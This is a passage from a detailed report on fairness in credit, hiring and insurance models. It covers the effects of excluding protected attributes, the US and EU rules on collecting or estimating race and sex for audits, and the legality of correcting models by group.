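where c is how much riskier members of B are than members of A with the same features. In the invented lender's table, c is 5 points. A member of B in postcode U, where 80% of applicants belong to A, gains 4 points, as the estimate falls from 10% to 6%. A member of B in V gains only 1 point. If the remaining features revealed group membership perfectly, P(A | x) would be zero for every member of B and the deletion would change nothing.

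Whether removing an attribute helps or hurts a group depends on the sign of c. In the data used by Coots and colleagues, c was negative for women, so removing gender raised their estimated risk. It was positive for Black borrowers, so removing race lowered theirs.

The difference can also vary with the features, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. Gillis describes a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, the lack of a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower. A model without race as an input gives the degree the same weight for everyone, and that weight will mostly suit the larger group. In her simulation, adding race brought the two groups' estimated risks closer together. She warns that adding race is unlikely to have this effect when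 race has its own direct relationship to default.

Finally, the outcome data may make a group seem riskier or safer than it is. If a hiring model learns from the ratings of supervisors who underrate women, deleting sex will help women to the extent that other features do not reveal it. In credit, the data can make women seem safer than they are, because a bank whose loan officers were once stricter with women will have lent to unusually safe women. This could explain some of women's apparent advantage in the credit studies, which would then overstate how much deleting sex harms women.

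### Which exclusions narrow a gap

Studies covering different countries, decades and types of model suggest that removing sex from a credit model is a poor way to help women. There is much less evidence on race, but the most detailed audit suggests that excluding it gives Black borrowers somewhat better terms than their default rates alone would. Also removing a few correlated features would probably have a modest effect and make predictions less accurate.

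Banning a feature is most likely to narrow a gap between groups when they differ greatly on it and firms have no good substitute. It is riskiest when the feature is the best evidence some members of the group have in their favour, or when the decision-maker can see an applicant's name and fill in the missing information with a stereotype.

Most of this evidence is dated. Agan and Starr tested recruiters in 2015, in a different job market, and many employers now use software to rank applications before anyone reads them. Even the audit by Coots and colleagues uses loans from 2019, although boosted trees remain a standard method.

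A better credit study would score every new applicant with one model that includes the protected attribute, one that leaves it out, and others that also leave out suspected proxies. The lender would make its decisions with a lawful model, so the scores from the model that includes the attribute would affect nobody. It would also approve a small random sample of the applicants it normally rejects, to learn how they repay. American mortgage lenders are well placed to do this because they already collect applicants' race and sex. The study should report approvals, prices and defaults for each group, since a loss may show up in only one of these measures.

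For hiring, a large employer or software vendor could remove a feature from its model for a random half of its vacancies, then track who gets hired and how long they stay. For insurance, researchers could collect quotes for the same set of invented drivers before and after a state bans a feature, and compare them with quotes in states that still allow it. Average premiums alone would not isolate the effect of a ban. Michigan, for example, banned pricing by sex in the same reform that changed its rules on medical cover, so either change could explain a difference in what women pay there.

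## Whether a firm can audit without holding the attribute

Testing whether a model disadvantages a group requires knowing which applicants belong to that group, but the law often limits firms' access to this information. American lenders cannot legally ask most borrowers about race or sex, and European firms need a special legal ground to record ethnic origin. A firm that follows these rules may therefore be unable to tell whether it is complying with discrimination law.

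Restrictions on asking applicants about protected attributes made sense when a loan officer read each application, because an officer who does not know an applicant's race has less chance to hold it against them. A lender that uses a model can keep race data out of the model and show it only to the staff who test the results. But once the lender has the data, someone can leak it, steal it or use it for another purpose.

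### What American lenders may ask

The main ban, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, prohibits a lender from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant or anyone else in connection with a credit transaction. The lender may ask for an applicant's age, and may offer titles such as Ms and Mr if the form makes clear that choosing one is optional. A car lender can therefore compare older and younger borrowers but usually has no reliable record of race or sex.

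US mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor lenders' conduct. Applicants may refuse to answer. According to the CFPB, the lender must then note the refusal and record what it can from the applicant's appearance or surname, so US mortgage data include some guesses.

Lenders to small businesses will have to collect similar data about the owners. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the new compliance date is 1 January 2028, and the requirement now covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 eligible loans (up from 100) in each of two consecutive years, and only borrowers with annual revenue of $1 million or less. The CFPB also dropped pricing and reasons for denial from the required data, so an auditor will be able to compare approval rates from these reports, but not interest rates.

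The ban has two other exceptions that matter for audits. A lender may collect the data if a court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency, including a state agency, requires it, so a state attorney general's settlement with a lender could require it to ask borrowers about race. A lender may also ask on its own initiative as part of a "self-test", but it must then tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is checking its compliance with the credit statute, and that the law forbids it to discriminate because of their answer or refusal.

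The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a voluntary self-test privileged, so regulators and claimants generally cannot obtain them. To keep the privilege, the lender must take corrective action if the results show that a violation is more likely than not, under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*.

The privilege also does not cover the most common kind of audit. The definition of a self-test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which the CFPB took over from the Federal Reserve, requires the test to create information that the lender could not derive from its loan or application files. Asking applicants about their race meets this requirement, but estimating it from the surnames and addresses already on file apparently does not, so the rule would not protect those results.

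The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact also complicates self-testing. A self-test must be designed to measure compliance with the credit statute, which the CFPB now says covers only intentional discrimination. A lender that surveys borrowers purely to look for disparate impact is arguably not conducting a self-test, and so has no permission to ask about protected attributes. Looking for similar applicants whom the lender treated differently would be safer. The new reading might also let a lender that finds an unintended disparity keep its results privileged without correcting anything, since it would not have found a violation.

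### The records that employers keep

Federal law does not ban employers from asking about race or sex, and large employers have had to report on both for 60 years. Companies with at least 100 employees must file an annual form, the EEO-1, that counts their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

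On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and five similar reports. The EEOC (2026) argues that collecting the data from every large employer, without any allegation against them, is unnecessary and may be unconstitutional. It also thinks the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to make their numbers look better. It would still ask for such data when investigating a complaint. Seyfarth points out that ending the reports requires a final rule. Comments closed on 24 August, and the EEOC had apparently not issued one by early December.

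The EEO-1 is of limited use for auditing a hiring model because it counts a company's employees, not its applicants, and so cannot show whom the model rejected. The records required by the Uniform Guidelines are more useful because they are meant to show the effect of each selection procedure. The EEOC plans to rescind both sets of requirements, which together have formed the legal basis on which employers collect race and sex data, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026).

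Employers could still choose to ask applicants about race, and some states would still require reports. But an employer that asks when no rule requires it has to explain why, and a rejected applicant could cite the question as evidence of intent, so some employers would probably stop asking.

### Estimating group membership

A lender that cannot ask can estimate. The standard American method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname. It then uses the applicant's address to update those figures by Bayes' rule:

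P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

(0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.6 / 2.2 = 0.73

The four is the share of all Black Americans who live in the area divided by the share of all white Americans who do, not the ratio of Black to white residents there. The method also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true.

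Regulators have also relied on such estimates. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department used them in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. When the CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, several of the amendment's supporters asked it to confirm that lenders could keep using the estimates, since other federal and state laws still prohibit disparate impact. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws.

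The CFPB did not forbid lenders from estimating protected attributes either. Section 1002.5 restricts what a lender may ask, and a lender can make an estimate without asking the applicant anything. However, the same rule describes lenders' analyses of protected groups as a step towards unconstitutional balancing by race. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a lender not to share its estimates with the people who design its models.

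### How wrong the estimates can be

An auditor who estimates a 0.73 probability that an applicant is Black, and 0.27 that the applicant is white, can either label the applicant as Black or count the applicant as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. Labelling generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that varied greatly with the probability required for a label. Fractional counting tended to understate the disparity.

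The invented lender's table shows how both errors arise. Suppose an auditor knows only each applicant's postcode, and so estimates an 80% chance that a resident of V belongs to group B and a 20% chance that a resident of U does. One lender approves everyone in U and nobody in V, while another secretly approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

| Gap in approval rates between A and B | Lender that decides by postcode | Lender that decides by group |
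|---|---|---|
| True gap | 60 points | 100 points |
| Labelling everyone with the likelier group | 100 points | 60 points |
| Weighting by probability | 60 points | 36 points |
| Range consistent with the data | 60 points exactly | 20 to 100 points |

Weighting works perfectly for the first lender because group membership makes no difference to its decisions within a postcode. It works badly for the second, which treats neighbours differently by group. The auditor sees only that this lender approves 80% of U and 20% of V, and the estimates spread those approvals across both groups. Chen and colleagues showed that the error in weighting depends on how strongly approval is associated with group membership among people with the same estimated probability. The method is therefore least reliable when a lender discriminates directly.

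*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) proposes finding every disparity consistent with the data and reporting the range instead of a single figure. The second lender approved 400 of the 500 applicants in U and 100 of the 500 in V. It might have approved all or none of the 100 members of B in U, and the 100 people it approved in V might all belong to B or all to A. It therefore approved between 0 and 200 of the 500 members of B, or 0% to 40%, and between 60% and 100% of A. The gap could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percentage points.

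A range this wide may be of little use in court, but it accurately reflects what the auditor knows. Adding surnames would narrow it, because the probabilities would move closer to 0 or 1. More applicants would not help, since the uncertainty comes from the missing labels.

Later research has tried to narrow the range with extra assumptions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues compared the weighted estimate with one that divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in estimated group membership. For the second lender, this gives 60 / 0.6 = 100 points, so the true gap should lie between 36 and 100 points. This holds if group membership and the estimated probability each affect approvals in the same direction when the other stays fixed. Applying the method to American tax records, they found that the tax authority audited Black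 taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a range that is also wide but excludes equal audit rates.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues) assumes instead that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Its method cut the error by up to 84% on North Carolina voter records, which include race. The assumption is plausible for a credit model that never receives names but doubtful for a recruiter who reads them.

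Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that errors in estimated race reduced the measured racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43%. The method often misses Black owners who live in affluent, mostly white areas. A lender that relied on these estimates to narrow its gap could help applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods while overlooking Black applicants elsewhere.

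These findings justify caution about small disparities, in both directions, but they are a poor reason to stop estimating. A large gap in estimated approvals needs an explanation even if its exact size is uncertain, and a lender with no estimates would miss it.

### Why ethnicity is harder to audit in Europe

European firms can audit for sex and age fairly easily, because neither is special-category data. A lender normally knows its customers' dates of birth and often their sex. It must tell people how it uses this data, but its interest in avoiding unlawful discrimination should usually give it sufficient legal grounds for the audit.

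Ethnic origin falls under the ban in Article 9, which is awkward because EU equality law protects it in more fields than any other attribute. The position in the United States is different again:

| Who is auditing | Race or ethnic origin | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage lender | Must ask | Must ask | On file |
| US consumer lender | May ask only under an exception, such as a self-test | Same, apart from an optional title | May ask |
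| US employer | May ask; large employers report on staff | Same | On file for staff, often missing for applicants |
| EU lender or employer | Needs an exception to Article 9 | Ordinary data | Ordinary data |

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception for audits and concluded that, in many circumstances, it prohibited using the special-category data that audits need. Consent is a weak legal basis, and the exception for substantial public interest needs a law to support it. Britain passed such a law in 2018, while still an EU member, to let organisations monitor equality of treatment.

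The argument for an exception is that a firm cannot correct discrimination it cannot detect. The main argument against it is that a register of ethnic origin can do harm, whatever its original purpose. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Firms might also collect the data in the name of fairness and then use them for marketing, or run the test and ignore the result. Good safeguards reduce the first two risks, but the third requires a duty to act on the results.

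Article 9 very probably covers American-style estimates of ethnicity too. Such estimates are also technically harder to make in countries such as France and Germany, which do not record ethnicity in their censuses and so have no equivalent of the American surname tables.

### Articles 10(5) and 4a of the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act created an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, essentially the companies that develop them. A bank that bought its credit model could not rely on it, nor could a car insurer, since car insurance is not on the high-risk list. The exception was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, Regulation 2026/1744 replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the firms that use a system) and AI systems that are not high-risk.

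Article 4a keeps the six conditions of the old provision:

1. **No other data would work.** The firm must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A lender testing for ethnic disparities can often show this, because artificial applicants cannot reveal how its real applicants fared.
2. **Limits on reuse.** The firm must restrict reuse by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
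3. **Controlled access.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the firm must document their access.
4. **No access by other parties.** The firm may not transmit the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. **Deletion.** The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. **Written reasons.** Its records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

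The fourth condition could prevent audits by outsiders, which are the most credible kind. A firm could argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not an "other party", because the GDPR distinguishes such contractors from third parties, but that auditor would be less independent. The fifth condition suits a single repair better than regular monitoring. A model that passes this year may fail next year as its applicants change, so the firm would have to justify collecting the data again.

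Data protection authorities accepted a wider exception in principle but objected to the European Commission's draft, which replaced "strictly necessary" with a looser standard of necessity. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the legislature to restore the stricter wording and to limit the wider exception to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The final regulation requires strict necessity. The proposed limit to serious effects matters more for minor uses of AI than for the models discussed here, because refusing someone a loan or a job should meet almost any test of seriousness.

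Article 4a permits a firm to use the data but does not require anyone to supply them. A lender still has to persuade applicants to state their ethnic origin, and those who distrust the lender most may be least willing to answer. The exception also applies only to AI systems. A bank that tries to escape the Act's duties by arguing that its logistic regression is too simple to count as AI would also lose this permission.

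### Audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires annual independent bias audits of hiring tools even though the demographic data are incomplete. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor does the same with the share of each group scoring above the median. The law requires these figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

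The city does not let auditors use estimated group membership. They must rely on what applicants report or, if there is too little of that, on test data. This avoids estimation errors, but the auditor leaves out everyone who did not answer. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 300 men and 120 of 300 women who stated their sex. The published ratio is 1.00. Another 200 men and 200 women did not answer, and the tool selected 80 of those men and 40 of those women. Across all applicants, it selected 40% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of 0.80. The employer must publish the number of unknowns, so readers can see how many people were left out, but not how the selection rates would change if they were included.

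The rules also let vendors pool data from several employers. Pooling gives the auditor enough applicants in small groups, but it can hide a disparity at one employer behind better results at the others.

Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

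Interviews suggest that missing data and cautious lawyers are common obstacles outside New York too. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Many said their legal and compliance teams were reluctant to let them collect or use demographic data. Practitioners also doubted the accuracy of the data they had. In an earlier study by Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), practitioners asked for ways to audit with only coarse information, such as the make-up of a neighbourhood. Such methods need care because of the errors described above.

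### Keeping the data out of the firm's hands

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) suggests that a trusted third party could hold the protected attributes. The firm would send it the model's decisions, and the third party would match them to people's groups and return only the totals for each group. The firm could then measure disparities between groups without learning which group anyone belongs to.

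A Dutch audit shows that bias can be measured even when the organisation being audited does not hold the protected attribute. The agency that pays student grants had used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud. The profile used features such as type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not origin. The agency had no data on students' origins, but Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did. In 2024 it gave Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, group totals covering more than 300,000 students. The totals showed that the agency had selected students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often.

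Encryption can go further and keep any single organisation from holding the attribute. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) showed how to check a model, and even train one, on encrypted attributes. A simple version splits each applicant's answer, 1 for group B and 0 otherwise, into two random-looking numbers. For an applicant in group B, the applicant's device picks a random number below 10,000, say 4,170, and sends it to the lender, then sends 5,831 to the auditor. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group, but together they add up to 10,001, which leaves 1 after subtracting 10,000.

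The lender then adds up its numbers for all 500 applicants it approved, and the auditor does the same with its own. They add the two sums together and subtract 10,000 repeatedly until less than 10,000 remains. For the invented lender, the remainder is 100, which is the number of approved applicants who belong to B. The same calculation for rejected applicants gives 400, so the approval rate for B is 20%.

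This protects individuals only if the lender and the auditor do not share their lists. They must also refuse to calculate totals for very small groups, or for two groups that differ by one person, since the difference between the totals would reveal that person's answer. The method also does not ensure that people answer, or that they answer truthfully.

It also does not remove the legal obstacles. An American lender that has an auditor's software ask applicants about race probably still counts as asking, so it would need an exception such as a self-test. In Europe, the split answers probably remain personal data as long as the parties can recombine them, and Article 4a's fourth condition makes it risky to involve another party. A statistics office avoids much of this because it already holds its data under its own legal powers, but it can supply only what it records. The Dutch office could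 use country of birth and parents' origins, which would not identify a Roma applicant whose family has lived in the same country for centuries.

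## Whether the attribute may be used to correct a model

When a firm finds a disparity in its model, the most precise ways to reduce it use the protected attribute. A firm that is allowed to hold the attribute for an audit is not necessarily allowed to use it to correct the model.

The case for using the attribute is that an unaware model cannot separate real risk from group membership. The law professor Daniel Ho told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that it is "hard to be fair if you're not aware" of how an algorithm affects different groups. In the invented lender's unaware model, living in postcode V adds five points to the estimated risk of default. Only data on group membership can show that three of those points are a proxy effect. Without that data, the lender can either keep postcode and continue penalising people for their neighbours' ethnicity, or delete it and also lose the real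 information it carries.

The objection to correcting a model by group is that the correction is itself discrimination. Any correction that changes who gets a loan leaves some applicants worse off, and most of them did nothing to cause the disparity. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard* (2023), "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Like Justice Stevens's argument in *Manhart*, the objection is about individuals, so a better average result for group B doesn't answer the complaint of a rejected member of group A. But the objection is much stronger against some corrections than others.

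### Four ways to correct a model

The mildest method is to choose the least discriminatory of several models that are about equally accurate. The firm uses the attribute to choose the model, but the model never takes a person's group as an input.

A fairness penalty brings the attribute into training. The training program then minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)²

where the developer chooses λ, the price of a gap. Suppose the invented lender measures error as the average squared error in estimated risk, and the gap as the difference between the two groups' average estimates. The weight on postcode becomes 5 / (1 + 1.44λ) points. With no penalty it is 5 points. With λ at 1 it is about 2, which happens to match what postcode contributes within each group. With λ at 5 it is only 0.6, so the penalty has removed most of the real difference too. A penalty can also reward irrelevant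 features. In an example from Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, a hiring model trained to treat the sexes more equally favours long hair, which helps some long-haired men and hurts some short-haired women.

The third method trains the model with the attribute and averages the attribute out before use, as in the discrimination-free price. This removes only the proxy effect, and neighbours from different groups receive the same estimate. However, the lender would now estimate the default risk in U at 7.5%, when only 6% of residents default, so residents might pay more.

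The most direct method uses each applicant's group when deciding, usually to set separate cut-offs. Suppose the lender keeps its unaware model and its 10% limit for group A but raises the limit to 12% for group B. It would approve all of B and 80% of A. The 100 members of A that it rejects have a 7% default rate, while the 400 members of B that it newly approves have a 12% default rate. The lender's profit would fall from $20,000 to $12,000, less than the $15,000 it would earn by approving everyone.

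The likely legal position of each method in December 2026 is:

| Method | US credit | US hiring | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among models after testing | Probably lawful, but the CFPB's rule makes the motive risky | Probably lawful before the model is in use | Very probably lawful |
| Fairness penalty in training | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Training with the attribute, then averaging it out | Uncertain, with the CFPB's wording against it | Uncertain, probably lawful | Probably lawful for sex; uncertain for ethnic origin in consumer credit |
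| Separate cut-offs | Almost certainly unlawful by race or sex | Almost certainly unlawful by race or sex | Unlawful unless national law allows it as positive action |

Whether American insurers may use a protected attribute to correct a model depends on state law. Where a state lets them price by sex, it should also be lawful to train a model with sex as an input and then average its predictions over sex.

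### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s the federal employment service reported job-seekers' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, so a Black applicant could receive a higher score than a white applicant with the same answers. Congress ended the practice in 1991 by adding section 703(l) to Title VII. The section forbids employers, even those with good intentions, to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer could argue that a model which ranks CVs is not a test, but the argument would probably fail because the model serves the same purpose.

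Section 703(l) is less of an obstacle to methods that score everyone by the same rule. Nassau County, New York, gave police candidates an exam with 25 sections, studied the results by race, and then counted only nine sections, partly to reduce the racial disparity in scores. When unsuccessful candidates sued, a federal appeals court held in *Hayden v County of Nassau* (1999) that the county had not adjusted scores by race, because it had marked every candidate in the same way. Choosing among models after testing them for racial disparities is very similar.

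Ten years later, the Supreme Court made it harder to change a test after seeing the results. New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose fire captains and lieutenants. Black candidates passed the captains' exam at about 59% of the white rate, well below the four-fifths benchmark, and none scored high enough for immediate promotion to either rank. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

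In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that discarding the exam results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, and that fear of a lawsuit alone could not excuse it. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

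The Court distinguished this from designing a test, because before giving one, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. This suggests that an employer should compare models on past data and choose one before scoring anybody for a real job. If managers see the ranking for a vacancy, dislike its racial balance and rescore the applicants with another model, they are doing roughly what New Haven did.

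### Whether choosing a fairer model is discrimination

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, asks whether an employer may give a model data on race to offset the disparate impact of a model that lacks it. He and others have tried to justify such models under affirmative action case law. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that this case law is unfavorable, because the university admissions decisions required individual consideration and barred formal weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 points towards admission. A model that gives weight to race does much the same thing, though it measures the weight more exactly.

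Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that the first question is whether a correction discriminates at all, because a firm needs a special justification only if it does. Many corrections do not. Building a model involves choices about the data, the outcome to predict and the features to include, so several models can be equally accurate without any one of them being the correct one. An applicant who would have succeeded under one of these models was therefore not entitled to that result.

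On this view, a firm is removing an unfair obstacle rather than preferring one group when it collects better data on an under-represented group or rejects an outcome that reflects managers' bias. Kim accepts that some methods are probably unlawful and considers the legality of many uses of race at the moment of prediction unclear.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion leaves far less room to correct a model, since it objects even to neutral steps meant to alter the racial balance. Under the opinion, a firm that chose one of two equally accurate models in order to hire more Black applicants would be discriminating against the applicants who lost out, because its motive would be enough even if there were no correct model.

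Kim's argument is the stronger one under existing precedent. *Ricci* allows employers to consider race when they design a test, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a problem by neutral means. The opinion relies heavily on cases about government decisions and on a dissent. But the Court has become more suspicious of racial motives since 2015, so employers cannot treat the point as settled. The aim of a fairness penalty is especially easy to prove because the developer has written it into the training code.

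A firm that averages the attribute out has a stronger answer to a claim about motive. It can say that it wanted to stop scoring people by race and would have made the same correction whichever group gained. The size of the proxy effect determines the size of the correction, whereas a developer who uses a penalty can raise it until the results reach a target.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends separate "tracks", in which a model uses each person's race or other group membership to decide how much weight to give other features. For example, a lender might weigh work experience differently for women and men, then apply the same risk limit to everyone. According to Hellman, the law restricts such uses less than many designers assume. She agrees that separate cut-offs are disparate treatment, just as a court would clearly discriminate if it convicted white defendants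 only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not.

Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, reject her distinction. They argue that separate tracks also rely on generalisations about race and directly affect individuals. They see a different advantage in separate tracks, which can in principle improve matters for every group by making predictions more accurate, whereas a stricter cut-off for one group worsens the prospects of everyone in it.

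This is a good moral reason to prefer tracks, but it would probably fail as a defence in an American credit or hiring case. Two applicants who differ only in sex would receive different scores, and *Manhart* rejected unequal treatment based on a generalisation about sex, even an accurate one. Regulation B is clearer still, because it bars the use of any prohibited basis except age as a variable in a scoring system. That wording could also prohibit the averaging method. A lender could reply that its finished system has no such variable, but its developers used one to calculate the weights.

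Federal law is less strict about age and probably permits a more generous cut-off for older applicants, though some state laws do not. Section 703(l) does not mention age, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v Cline* (2004) that the federal statute on age discrimination does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Credit law likewise lets lenders favour applicants aged 62 or over.

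### What Students for Fair Admissions reaches

*Students for Fair Admissions* ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Supreme Court applied the Constitution, which does not bind private banks or employers, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds. It did not interpret Title VII or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Court objected that the universities used race against some applicants in a competition for limited places, relied on stereotypes and set no end date. These objections apply strongly to separate cut-offs by race, but barely to a model that would give a person the same score whatever their race.

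Its influence still extends to private firms. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court relied on section 1981, which also applies to loans but does not cover sex discrimination.

Ho and Xiang looked for a safer legal basis in government contracting. Courts upheld some public agencies' preferences for minority-owned firms when the agency had evidence of discrimination and fitted the preference to it. A developer can measure how far a model understates a group's prospects and correct it by that amount, which is more precise than most contracting programmes. But this basis is weaker than it was in 2020. A federal court in Texas ruled against racial preferences at the Minority Business Development Agency in 2024, and the Office of Legal Counsel reads recent Supreme Court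 decisions as allowing racial remedies only for specific instances of past discrimination.

### The federal retreat from voluntary programmes

The EEOC's 1979 guidelines let employers take account of race or sex to correct an actual or potential adverse impact found by an internal review. The agency voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind them. The EEOC (2026) says they contradicted the text of Title VII, which gives every individual the same protection.

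Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* explains that, since 6 July, employers can no longer defend a new decision by showing they followed the guidelines in good faith, though the defence may survive for earlier decisions. The EEOC's vote to rescind them did not overrule *United Steelworkers v Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a temporary plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests, but does not say outright, that later cases have undermined *Weber*. Even if *Weber* survives, it is little help with a scoring model, because Congress passed the specific ban on adjusting scores 12 years later.

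In lending, special purpose credit programs were the clearest lawful way to apply different standards by race or sex. A bank could offer easier terms to a group that would otherwise probably have been refused credit or offered a worse deal. The 2026 rule no longer lets for-profit lenders do this. The CFPB reasons that such a program is justified only if people cannot get credit because of their race or sex, and that refusing credit for that reason is already illegal. This reasoning overlooks people whom lenders refuse because of neutral features with unequal effects, which the same rule made lawful under the credit statute.

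For-profit programmes may still select borrowers by religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, but the lender must show, for each borrower, that it would otherwise have refused the loan because of that characteristic. Critics told the CFPB that no lender would do this, because it would amount to admitting discrimination. If a court strikes down only the rule's ban on using race or sex, the same condition would apply to those characteristics, with much the same effect as the ban.

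Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the rule leaves programmes run by governments and non-profits unchanged. The CFPB confirms that lenders may target places or income levels if the programme is open to everyone in that place or at that income level and the criteria are not proxies or pretexts. The invented lender could therefore offer cheaper loans throughout postcode V to attract customers, but not if it chose V to reach group B.

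In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes. Their notice, *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026), says that federal law does not authorise general "equity" initiatives without specific cases of unlawful discrimination. Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* reports that the Federal Reserve, the eighth agency behind the statement, withdrew it separately.

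### Positive action in Europe

EU law has an explicit exception for "positive action", meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The CJEU has set the limits of this exception case by case, mostly in disputes about women in public employment.

*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a rule that required the city of Bremen to promote a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court rejected the rule because it gave women absolute and unconditional priority. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia because that rule made an exception if reasons specific to the male candidate favoured him. An employer could therefore prefer the woman as long as somebody considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule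 that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

A hiring model with a pass mark of 80 for men and 70 for women would almost certainly be unlawful under *Abrahamsson* if the scores measure merit. But few models are accurate enough to show that a candidate who scores 81 is better than one who scores 79. An employer could treat a man and a woman with those scores as equal and prefer the woman if women are under-represented, provided that a person first looks for reasons to choose the man. A program that applied the preference automatically would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*.

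Employers have more freedom in shortlisting than in hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women where women were under-represented, because an interview offers a chance at a job rather than the job itself. Many hiring models are used only to decide whom to interview, so an employer might lawfully invite every woman who meets the requirements of the post, even if the model ranks some of them below men who are not invited.

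The Racial Equality Directive and Directive 2004/113 allow member states to adopt positive action on ethnic origin and sex, respectively, in goods and services, including loans. A bank therefore needs a basis in national law. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act provides one by letting private parties take suitable and proportionate steps to offset existing disadvantages. The CJEU had apparently not ruled on positive action in a lending model by early December 2026. Separate cut-offs for different groups would be hard to defend as proportionate if a neutral change, such as adding rent records, would achieve nearly as much.

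### Permission to process is not permission to treat differently

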